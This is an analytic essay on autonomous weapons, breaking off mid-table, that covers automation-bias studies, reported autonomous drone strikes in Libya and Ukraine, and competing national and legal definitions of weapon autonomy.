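Psychologists call excessive reliance on machines automation bias, and the opposite error algorithm aversion. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

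Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the rates include people who correctly changed a wrong answer. The task was also very hard for most participants. They averaged 53% in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50%, so they had good reason to listen to almost any adviser.

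Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following an AI's wrong advice | 8% | 18% |

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the results, but they cannot prove it because the cadets took the survey three years after the public, when AI tools were more common.

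Even so, far more than 8% of the machine's errors would probably get past a cadet. The task has only two possible answers, so if a cadet is already wrong, wrong advice confirms the mistake. If the cadets were wrong on their own 23% of the time, as they were during practice, about 30% of the wrong advice would have led to a wrong final answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and take this as evidence of algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, you would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them. The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

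Other research suggests that people are more careful when they know the subject and the result matters to them. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four, where experts worked on tasks in their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

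That is encouraging for well-trained crews, but reliable machines may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets' survey took only about 12 minutes, so it could not show how they would behave at the end of a night shift, after weeks in which the machine had always been right.

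### Making the judgement before launch

Deveraux concludes that armed forces should worry less about what an operator can do after activating a weapon and more about what people must do beforehand. The proposed framework has four parts: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. The army would train and certify operators specifically for autonomous weapons. Which weapons commanders could use would depend on their level, with the most controversial ones reserved for higher headquarters. Staff would work through a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and time without human contact. After a mistake, investigators would look for the cause and record it in a database like those for aviation accidents.

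Deveraux argues that a certified staff that has planned a lawful attack in this way has exercised the human judgement that American policy requires. An operator might still supervise the weapon, but a commander could remove that duty if, for example, the unit was in danger of being overrun. This is realistic, since soldiers under attack have more urgent tasks than watching a tablet. But supervision could then end just when the situation was changing fastest and the plan was most likely to be out of date.

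Deveraux defines the "loop" too broadly, so that no weapon can be outside human control. Even a forgotten landmine would count as controlled, because humans designed it and decided where to use it. A standard that every weapon meets cannot help a commander decide whether to launch one. The checklist is more useful for that decision because a plan can fail it.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also wants commanders to agree in advance on what a weapon may do, because some systems act too fast for a supervisor to follow and others do nothing for so long that nobody can stay attentive. Devitt compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would prepare with simulations that slowed down a missile attack, or sped up weeks of underwater patrol, enough for them to understand each decision.

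Such a rehearsal might have shown that making a Patriot launcher ready in automatic mode was the same as ordering it to fire. But commanders can rehearse only the situations they think of, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this approach. After 2003 the army added cases like the two shootdowns to its Patriot training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

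## What have weapons done on their own in recent wars?

Since 2020, there have been several reports of weapons choosing their own targets in combat. Most come from one of the warring sides or a manufacturer, and they often show only that a weapon could have selected a target, not that it did.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, Libya's Turkish-backed Government of National Accord drove the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". News outlets suggested that killer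 robots might have hunted people for the first time.

The panel did not establish that, because it described how the weapons could work, not what happened in any particular attack. A missile that locks on before launch needs no data link either, although the word "find" suggests that the panel meant something more. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel also did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Remotely piloted drones, howitzers and rocket launchers took part in the same offensive, so it would be hard to attribute a death to a Kargu-2.

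An article in The Verge went further than the panel, reporting that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these attacks. In the panel's text, that phrase seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for law students.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the Kargu drone attacks autonomously and said that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. An engineer who had worked on the Kargu told Federico Borsari of CEPA much the same in 2023. The company's advertising is less clear. In a 2025 press release, STM called a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", then described a test in which it dived at its target "under operator control".

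If STM is right, a person chose each target in Libya and the drone determined only its path. If the drones searched for targets, as the panel implied, they also determined which object they hit, where, when and whether they struck at all. The panel also listed a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone from the earlier examples, among the weapons transferred to the same side. It attracted much less attention than the Kargu-2, although it is a clearer case of a weapon built to find its own targets.

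### Drones in Ukraine that steer the last stretch

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. In their attacks, AI is most commonly used to guide the drone to a target the pilot has already found. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and software follows it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails.

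Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI-guided drones at scale in early June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). By the summer of 2026, both were using AI at scale to guide drones over the last stretch of their flight but not to choose targets, Meduza reported in *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026).

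Such a drone has about as much autonomy as a missile that locks on before launch. If the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the strike, and the drone will hit the lorry it is tracking even if the lorry then turns to show a red cross.

### Why jamming pushes both sides to hand over more

A jammer drowns out the pilot's radio signal with noise. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer next to the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. If the pilot is 10 km from the target and the jammer transmits with the same power as the pilot, the two signals are equally strong when the drone is 5 km from both. At 1 km from the target, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the pilot's, and at 100 metres it is almost 10,000 times as strong. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

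Last-stretch guidance solves this problem as long as the pilot sees the target before the link fails. A drone flying at 90 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. But if jamming covers the last 10 km, the drone flies alone for almost seven minutes, and the pilot may never see the target. The drone must then fly to fixed coordinates or find a target by itself. Stronger jamming therefore makes the last human act come earlier in the flight, and can eventually leave the drone to choose its target as well as its path.

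Autonomous targeting is one way to get around jamming. Both sides also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot disrupt, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Militaries have other reasons to want drones that need no pilot. CSIS estimates that hitting one target with a first-person-view drone takes three to six people, and pilots have become prime targets themselves. A drone that sends no radio signals is also harder to detect. After a Russian drone without a control antenna hit a Ukrainian facility in July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned people that a drone detector would no longer save them, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

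### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack military aircraft at airfields deep inside Russia, in an operation it called Spiderweb. Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Just Security reports that operators still selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their route without a signal, recognise and rank targets with their cameras, and explode on impact.

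These accounts are compatible if a person chose a row of parked bombers and the software selected which bomber to hit. Under the American definitions, the row would probably count as a specific target group, which would make the drones semi-autonomous.

Letting the software choose among the bombers also posed little risk to civilians. Parked aircraft do not scatter like the tanks in the earlier example, and civilians own hardly anything that looks like a bomber at a military airfield. The same software would be much more dangerous on a road used by both army and farm lorries.

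### The dispute over the V2U

In 2025, Ukrainian forces encountered the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. Ukraine's defence intelligence said it can "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). If so, the people who launch it leave much more for the weapon to decide than a pilot does with last-stretch guidance.

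Some of the evidence comes from the wreckage of Russia's V2U drones. The V2U contains a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia, on a Chinese circuit board. It also has a laser sensor that points at the ground, possibly to compare the terrain with a stored map. Russia has reportedly launched the drones in groups of two to about six (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025).

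These parts do not prove that the drone chooses targets, because it could use the same camera and computer just to navigate. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that the drone's ability to recognise targets depends on how well its developers trained the software.

In April 2026, Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian technicians had found no parts in captured V2U drones that would let an operator control them. In combat, the drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate with one another using painted markings. A month earlier, in Rudaw's *AI still not making kill decisions in drone warfare*, Borsari had said that, on the available evidence, a human remained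 in or on the loop in decisions to engage targets.

Bondar and a colleague then contradicted themselves in a July 2026 CSIS paper. They wrote that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on board the drone, but in the next sentence they called the V2U "fully autonomous". They later wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The most charitable explanation is that the paper used two standards. It seems to call a drone end-to-end autonomous if people give it only a goal and the drone plans a route, finds a target and works out how to strike it. A V2U that follows a planned route and then picks something to attack would not meet that standard, but it would still be an autonomous weapon by the Department of Defense's definition. The paper does not make this distinction, so readers cannot tell from either label how much the V2U decides. It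 would be more useful to know how large an area it searches, which types of object it attacks and what it does if it finds none.

The V2U has also reportedly harmed civilians. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that V2Us have attacked groups of people, including at markets. This is weak evidence, because an AI wrote the summary from press coverage. Even if it is accurate, better recognition software would help only if the drones' software had mistaken civilians for soldiers. Its target profile might instead have covered any group of people, or someone might have sent the drones to a market on purpose.

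### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators found that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it was supposed to choose an object by itself, most likely a propane tank (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

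The investigators could read the drone's computer because the Russians had not encrypted it. They said it contained pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which types of target the drone was trained to recognise. This is stronger evidence than a missing antenna, but it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw two other drones and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

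Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That seems inconsistent with Bondar's April report, which said that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. Perhaps investigators documented one case better than the other.

The drone had less freedom than "guided entirely by AI" suggests, because people chose the petrol station and the software chose only among the objects there. If the station was the target, the software chose only where to hit it, but if the tank was the target, the software selected the target itself. Either way, a drone searching a whole valley for radars has far more freedom.

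The software's choice of target does not seem to have caused the deaths, either. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded. A better target profile would not have prevented that. Even if the drone had hit a propane tank as planned, it could have killed people nearby, because its operators had sent it to a petrol station in a city.

Ukraine is developing similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), another AI-written summary, reports that in September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry recommended buying drones from six of seven companies after testing whether the drones could detect and strike moving ground targets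 autonomously.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten drones in a "Terminator mode" cut their radio links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. If this is true, the drones decided nearly everything except the general area they searched. But Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A drone developer also has a commercial reason to make such a claim.

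### Why outsiders can rarely tell who chose the target

An attack looks the same from the ground whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." The difference is in the software and its settings, which the explosion may destroy. A drone without a radio link also sends back no video, so even its users may have no record of what it detected.

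An unexploded drone can reveal more, although each kind of evidence leaves something open.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no cable | Nobody steered the drone at the end | Whether a person had chosen the target before launch |
| Terrain pictures in the computer | The drone could navigate by camera | Whether it also looked for targets |
| Software that recognises certain objects | The drone could search for those objects | Whether it used the software, and over how large an area |
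| Settings for the search area, time limit and permitted targets | How much people left open | What the users knew about civilians in the area |

The settings in the last row would be the most useful for judging an attack, but only the attackers can easily supply them. They may prefer to say that a person made the decision, or to blame a malfunction. The side under attack also has reasons to emphasise that a machine did the killing.

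### Weapons that people use below their limits

Knowing a weapon's hardware is not enough to tell how much it decided for itself in a particular attack, because operators may keep control of things it can do alone. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment. According to Just Security, earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, but operators still piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive. Anduril's Altius drones could also attack alone but reportedly need an operator's approval.

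An army can remove such a restriction as easily as it imposed it. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, warns that armed forces still approve weapons as if they were fixed hardware, although a software update a week later could greatly expand what those weapons do. If the autonomous mode is already installed, a commander under pressure might not need an update to use it.

A restriction, such as requiring a person to approve every strike, can also weaken without anyone changing it. Anduril describes teams of drones commanded by a single operator. Suppose one operator supervises 12 drones and each finds a possible target every two minutes. The operator then has to judge one target every ten seconds. A person still approves every strike, but has little time to notice a mistake such as a crane identified as a launcher.

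### When command software assigns the targets

Target selection can also happen entirely outside the weapon. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers. It now combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. It also helps units tell friend from foe and keep their drones out of one another's way. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and the United States has the Maven Smart System.

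Such software could receive a drone picture of the enemy radar truck at the edge of the wood, label the truck as a radar, rank it above other targets, find the nearest available loitering munition and send it the truck's location. The munition would then have a specific target, like a missile whose crew picked one. Unless an officer approved the strike, the software would have selected the truck, but an inspector who examined only the munition would find a simple weapon that flies to a given location.

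CSIS therefore argues that the software is itself the autonomous weapon. It proposes that the definition cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands munitions from elsewhere. Like the American definition, this one depends on the human's role. It also draws attention to command software, where a mistake could do the most damage. Command software that mistakes cranes for launchers could send a munition to every crane in the province, while a single loitering munition with the same fault can hit only one.

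The argument is still mostly about what weapons might do in the future. CSIS expects such software to select and engage targets without a human in the loop "soon", but in the typical drone strike in Ukraine that it describes, a commander decides whether to attack. AI also assisted with targeting in the war in Iran, according to Small Wars Journal, which adds that a human keeps the final decision under current American concepts.

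CSIS's proposal is also broader than its definition. It would include any software agent in the armed forces whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could cover a program that only labels vehicles in drone videos, even if an officer reviews every label and approves every attack. Such a program can contribute to a wrongful death, as an outdated map can, but calling both weapons would make the category too broad to be much use.

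In a harder, intermediate case, suppose the software receives 300 sightings in an hour and shows an officer the five it ranks highest, and the officer approves three. In the American directive's terms, a person has selected those three targets, but the software excluded the 295 sightings the officer never considered. It may also have left out a picture that showed a school bus beside a targeted truck. How much of the choice was the officer's depends on whether the officer had the time and means to check what the software left out.

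## Is autonomy a difference in kind or only in degree?

Analysts disagree about whether Russia's V2U drone is "fully autonomous" partly because the phrase has no agreed meaning. Some governments and researchers think autonomous weapons are different in kind from guided missiles. Others think the difference is only in how much a weapon does for itself. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found 12 definitions from states and international organisations. They note that 30 states had backed a ban by August 2020, although there was no shared definition of what to ban.

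We can test the definitions by imagining a drone more capable than those in the earlier examples. Its commander tells it to make a valley safe for helicopters. The drone works out where air defences might be, decides where to look first, changes its plan as it gets new information, and chooses what to attack. The Harpy, by contrast, can only look for radar signals in the area it was given.

### Understanding what the commander wants

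*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011, reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would understand what its commander wanted and choose how to achieve it, whereas an automated system predictably follows fixed rules. The ministry thought this would require human-level situational understanding and concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or development qualified.

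The Ministry of Defence kept this definition in 2017 and added that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist. In a 2016 statement to the CCW talks, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, Britain said such a weapon would understand what a commander intended "and perhaps more importantly why".

The best argument for the British definition is the "why", the purpose behind a weapon's orders. A weapon that understood that purpose could call off an attack that no longer served it, like the pilot in the earlier example who finds the enemy's tanks have scattered. That ability does seem to be a difference in kind.

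The definition excludes nearly every weapon that exists. The 2011 note calls the Phalanx, the gun that defends ships against missiles, "fully automated". Under this definition, a drone could take off, search, attack and fly home without any help and still count as automated, not autonomous. The ministry acknowledged that going from a drone that reports targets to one that fires at them by itself would be "only a small technical step".

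Taddeo and Blanchard therefore object that Britain could use more and more such weapons while truthfully saying it had no autonomous ones. The objection is fair, but the ministry also said in the 2011 note that it had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain, whatever people called them.

The link between rules and predictability is also weaker than the doctrine suggests. Someone who knows all the Harpy's rules still cannot predict which radar it will attack without knowing which radars are switched on in the valley.

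In 2011 it was clear that nothing met the British standard. This is less clear today because language models can fly simulated drones from written instructions, as in Park and colleagues' tests. If a model turned "make the valley safe for helicopters" into a sensible search plan, it would be unclear whether it had understood the commander's intent. Under the 2011 note, a system that logically follows rules or instructions and lacks human-level understanding is only automated. All software follows instructions, so the classification depends on understanding, and the ministry offered no test for telling understanding from a good imitation of it.

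Oddly, the British definition also leaves out cruder weapons that attack whatever matches a pattern. It applies only to weapons capable of understanding, which would be safer to send out alone because they could recognise when an attack had become pointless or wrong.

### Who or what selects the target

The US Department of Defense and the ICRC define autonomous weapons by function, as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention.

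Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says in the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that the user of an autonomous weapon is uncertain about its specific target. She calls this "a really fundamental difference" from AI that only advises the people who choose targets.

As the ICRC applies it, the functional test includes devices as old and simple as mines. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the same committee that this kind of definition emphasises autonomy too much and AI too little. A system can have "dumb autonomy", as a landmine arguably does. AI also raises many of the same worries even when a person supervises it. Lubell would rather clarify the rules that apply to every weapon than define a special category.

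Hinds's answer is to use two definitions, a broad one for all the weapons that need some regulation and a narrower one for those to ban, such as unpredictable weapons and those that target people. This seems a good answer to the complaint that the test is too broad. Putting the Phalanx and a drone that hunts people in the same category is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the same rules must apply to both.

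The functional test has also gained support in diplomacy. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that the CCW's group of experts used similar wording in its 2026 report, but limited it to weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well. Debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill people, so a system that shoots only at missiles might count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

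### China's five criteria

In April 2018, China became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly endorse a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, according to Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* But its definition covered very little. China listed five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
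- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Wyatt points out that the third criterion excludes weapons that a person can override, such as the Phalanx. If a weapon must meet all five criteria, a manufacturer could exempt almost any weapon by adding an off switch, and armed forces would hardly want a weapon without one anyway. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between targets, so a ban on weapons that meet all five criteria would add little.

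An old anti-personnel mine is probably the existing weapon closest to the definition. It can kill, it needs no operator, a passer-by cannot switch it off, and it explodes under a soldier or a child. It lacks only the ability to learn. The Harpy is further from the definition, because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

Taddeo and Blanchard also quote a much broader definition that China's army used in 2011. It covered weapons that use AI to "automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". The 2018 definition requires a weapon to kill indiscriminately, so the better a weapon is at recognising the enemy, the less likely it is to count.

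### A scale without a clear border

Many researchers reject a sharp division. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which cites NATO, reports general agreement in the literature that autonomy is a spectrum, but NATO's glossary has separate entries for "automated" and "autonomous" systems. Boulanin's approach of judging each function separately also fits the spectrum view.

In 2018, the CCW's experts gave three reasons why it would be hard to set a general threshold for autonomy using technical criteria alone: autonomy is a spectrum, people's understanding of it changes as technology advances, and one weapon's functions can have different degrees of it. As an example of the second reason, a missile that steered itself would have seemed remarkably independent in 1930, but today hardly anyone would call it autonomous just for that.

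Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, tried to measure these differences. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that Roff collected public information on 284 weapons from the five largest arms-exporting countries and recorded about 20 capabilities for each. Roff then combined the capabilities into three indices: self-mobility (moving without help), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored highly on mobility and direction, but few if any could set their own goals or plan.

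Roff's three indices suggest that a single scale is too simple. A guided missile has more freedom than a mine in its path but less in its target, so ranking the two by overall autonomy requires deciding how much each ability should count.

An official also can't tell from a scale which weapons need special approval. The House of Lords committee accepted that autonomy is a spectrum but asked the government to adopt two categories. "Fully" autonomous weapons would identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention. "Partially" autonomous weapons would have varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement.

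The UK government refused to adopt any official definition of autonomous weapons. The main reason, according to the Ministry of Defence's 2024 *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, was that the ministry feared campaigners and other states would use a definition as the starting point for a ban. Such a ban might include weapons that could act alone but that Britain prevented from doing so.

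When the ministry asked for views on its regulations in February 2026, it described autonomous systems as those that sense, decide and act with "some degree of independent decision making", according to techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026). Many machines meet this definition, whereas almost none met the one Britain used 15 years earlier. The new wording comes from a review of safety and operating rules, so it does not settle what Britain would accept in a weapons treaty.

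### Six weapons compared

The table applies each account to the same six weapons. It assumes that the Harpy searches for radars without an operator's approval.

| Weapon | British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | US directive | ICRC | China, 2018 | What it does alone, on the spectrum view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | No | Not covered | No | No | Nothing once the bullet has left |
| Missile locked on before launch | No | No: semi-autonomous | No | No | Tracks and steers |
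| Anti-personnel mine | No | Not covered | Yes | No, but it meets four of the five criteria | Explodes when triggered |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | No: automated | Yes | Yes | No: the crew can stop it | Nearly every step, close to the ship |
| Harpy | No | Yes | Yes | No | Searches, identifies and attacks |
| Drone that plans its own search | Perhaps, if it understands the purpose | Yes | Yes | Only if it also learns, kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped | All of that, and planning |

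A government could therefore give up every autonomous weapon, as Britain or China defined them, and still keep the first five weapons in the table. Under the ICRC's definition, three of those five are autonomous, although the ICRC would regulate some of them rather than ban them.

The last column is the most informative but the hardest to turn into a rule. It shows that the Phalanx and the Harpy do similar things on their own, and differ mostly in where and for how long they do them. Norway's 2017 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard include, uses this difference to exclude "highly automatic" weapons already in use if they operate within tight enough limits on space and time. This probably excludes the Phalanx, but Norway did not say how tight the limits must be.

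### Is finding a match the same as selecting?

Roff finds the American definition unclear because it does not explain "select", and asks in Conn's article, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" Taddeo and Blanchard explain that if selecting a target does not include detecting it, readers may assume that a person has already detected it and overlook the problems that arise when a machine does the detecting.

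Suppose the Harpy's receiver picks up a single signal in the valley, and the signal matches its stored pattern. If we say that the commander selected the target by choosing the pattern, and that the Harpy only found an example, then hardly any weapon would count as autonomous. Treating a model of tank as a chosen target has the same drawback.

Suppose the Harpy detects three matching signals and uses its stored priorities to attack one. "Select" seems a more natural word here, because the drone has chosen one radar over two others. But it would be strange if the drone were autonomous when three radars were switched on and not when only one was. The commander knows the same amount about which radar it will hit in both cases.

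The most useful reading is that a weapon selects a target when its sensor readings determine which object it attacks and no person has chosen that object beforehand. On this reading, a drone selects a target when it finds a match, even if there is only one, because it would have flown past anything that didn't fit. Israel told the CCW talks in 2018 that people should not describe these weapons as "deciding" anything, and this reading does not require them to.

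A pressure mine is a borderline case on this reading, because it distinguishes between objects only by weight. Wyatt mentions a narrower view, from a scholar named Anderson, that an autonomous weapon must go through a process of identifying its target instead of merely responding to a stimulus, which would exclude the mine. But the Harpy also responds to a stimulus, a radio signal, which it compares with a stored pattern. The two devices differ in how much they measure and compare, which is a matter of degree, so the functional test does not completely avoid the spectrum.

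### A scale can contain a threshold

A gradual scale does not rule out a difference in kind. Water warms gradually but boils at a certain temperature. Other boundaries are less sharp, and noon is different from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when day becomes night.

The following orders show how a commander could hand over more and more of an attack:

- "Destroy that tank."
- "Destroy one of those four tanks on the bridge."
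- "Destroy the tanks in that wood", based on a report from 20 minutes ago.
- "Destroy any tank of that model in the valley."
- "Stop the enemy's advance."

Each order leaves a little more open than the one before. But the step from "the tanks in the wood" to "any tank of that model" is an important change, because from then on the commander no longer has particular tanks in mind, only a description.

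This change involves more than how much the commander leaves open. Suppose ten of the 1,000 vehicles in the valley are enemy radar trucks. One officer studies pictures of all ten, marks them on a map and lets the weapon attack any one of them. Another gives the weapon a radar profile, which happens to fit the same ten trucks. Both officers have left the weapon a choice of ten vehicles, so their orders would score the same on a scale that counted the remaining options. But if a civilian weather radar with a similar signal arrives an hour later, attacking it would be a mistake under the first officer's order, while under the second officer's order the weapon would be working as designed.

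The functional test sets its threshold at the point where commanders describe objects instead of picking them out. The British definition sets it further down the list, at "Stop the enemy's advance", where the commander describes a purpose and leaves the weapon to work out which objects matter. Both changes are real, and a weapon could cross the functional threshold without coming near the British one. The disagreement is mainly about which difference in kind should count, rather than whether one exists.

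The functional threshold is still blurred. "The tanks in that wood" refers to particular tanks, but it becomes more like a description as the report gets older and tanks come and go. Whether somebody chose a particular target is close to a yes-or-no question, but how much that choice controls the result is a matter of degree. The missile crew that fires on an old report in a busy strait, for example, has less control over what its missile hits.

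The amount of new technology in a weapon is a poor guide to whether it has crossed a threshold. The "small technical step" in the 2011 British note might be as simple as removing the instruction to wait for a person's approval, which would take a drone across the functional threshold at once. Years of work on a missile's seeker might not take the missile across it if crews still chose every target.

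### Combining a basic definition with a scale

Taddeo and Blanchard propose their own definition, with both a scale and a threshold. They treat autonomy, adaptability and human control as matters of degree, but say that a machine is autonomous only if it can change its internal states to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention. Internal states are the machine's current settings, such as the values in a neural network. A landmine fails this test because it only reacts to a trigger. A machine can pass whether it follows fixed rules or learns.

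The definition sets a lower threshold for autonomy than it seems to. A guided missile changes its internal state constantly as it updates its estimate of where the target is. The definition also requires that the weapon can "identify, select or attack" its target alone. Because of the word "or", a missile might count as autonomous even if its crew chose the truck it attacks. Taddeo and Blanchard probably don't intend this, since they approve of the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

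Lundgren and Wood, in their draft of November 2026, criticise this definition for covering only weapons "deployed with the purpose of" using physical force. An armed drone sent to take pictures would not count as an autonomous weapon until somebody ordered it to attack. The definition also leaves out jamming and cyberattacks. Their most serious objection is that it is not neutral, because nobody could properly test a weapon that rewrites its own programming, so using one would be illegal.

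That last objection seems to rest on a misreading of the definition, under which an autonomous weapon "may" be able to change the rules it runs on but doesn't have to be. Taddeo and Blanchard state elsewhere that rule-based systems qualify too. But they also insist that a definition should include the ability to adapt, which invites the misreading.

Lundgren and Wood also criticize the functional test. Read literally, it would include army dogs and human soldiers, since both can select and attack targets without further instructions. It might exclude a drone that is temporarily broken, because it cannot select targets. Their basic definition therefore covers "machine-based" weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time.

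They then add details to suit the purpose, such as the level of autonomy, which steps of the attack the weapon performs, whether it targets people or objects, whether it moves, and whether it operates in a swarm. A rule for weapons that attack people could then use a different definition from a rule for jammers. This combines the two views, since the basic definition determines which weapons belong to the category and the details describe how they differ within it.

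This is more practical than looking for one definition that suits everybody. But the framework does not explain "select", so Roff's question remains unanswered. It also has no scale for the level of autonomy, so users have to choose their own.

The suggested details omit two more important ones, how large an area the weapon may search and for how long. A Harpy searching one hillside for ten minutes would have the same description as one searching a whole province for two hours. Lundgren and Wood say that their list is incomplete and that others may add to it. Limits on area and time would be good first additions.

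## Why does it matter who or what picks the target?

A commander who describes targets instead of picking them has to judge an attack before knowing exactly what it will hit. This is a legal problem because the law of war requires several judgements about each attack, and some are hard to make hours in advance. Philosophers also raise moral objections that would apply even if the attack were lawful.

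### What an attacker must judge

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

| Rule | What the attacker must judge | For one target, at the shot | For a class of targets, hours before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Is this a military target? | Look at the target | Predict that everything matching the profile will be one |
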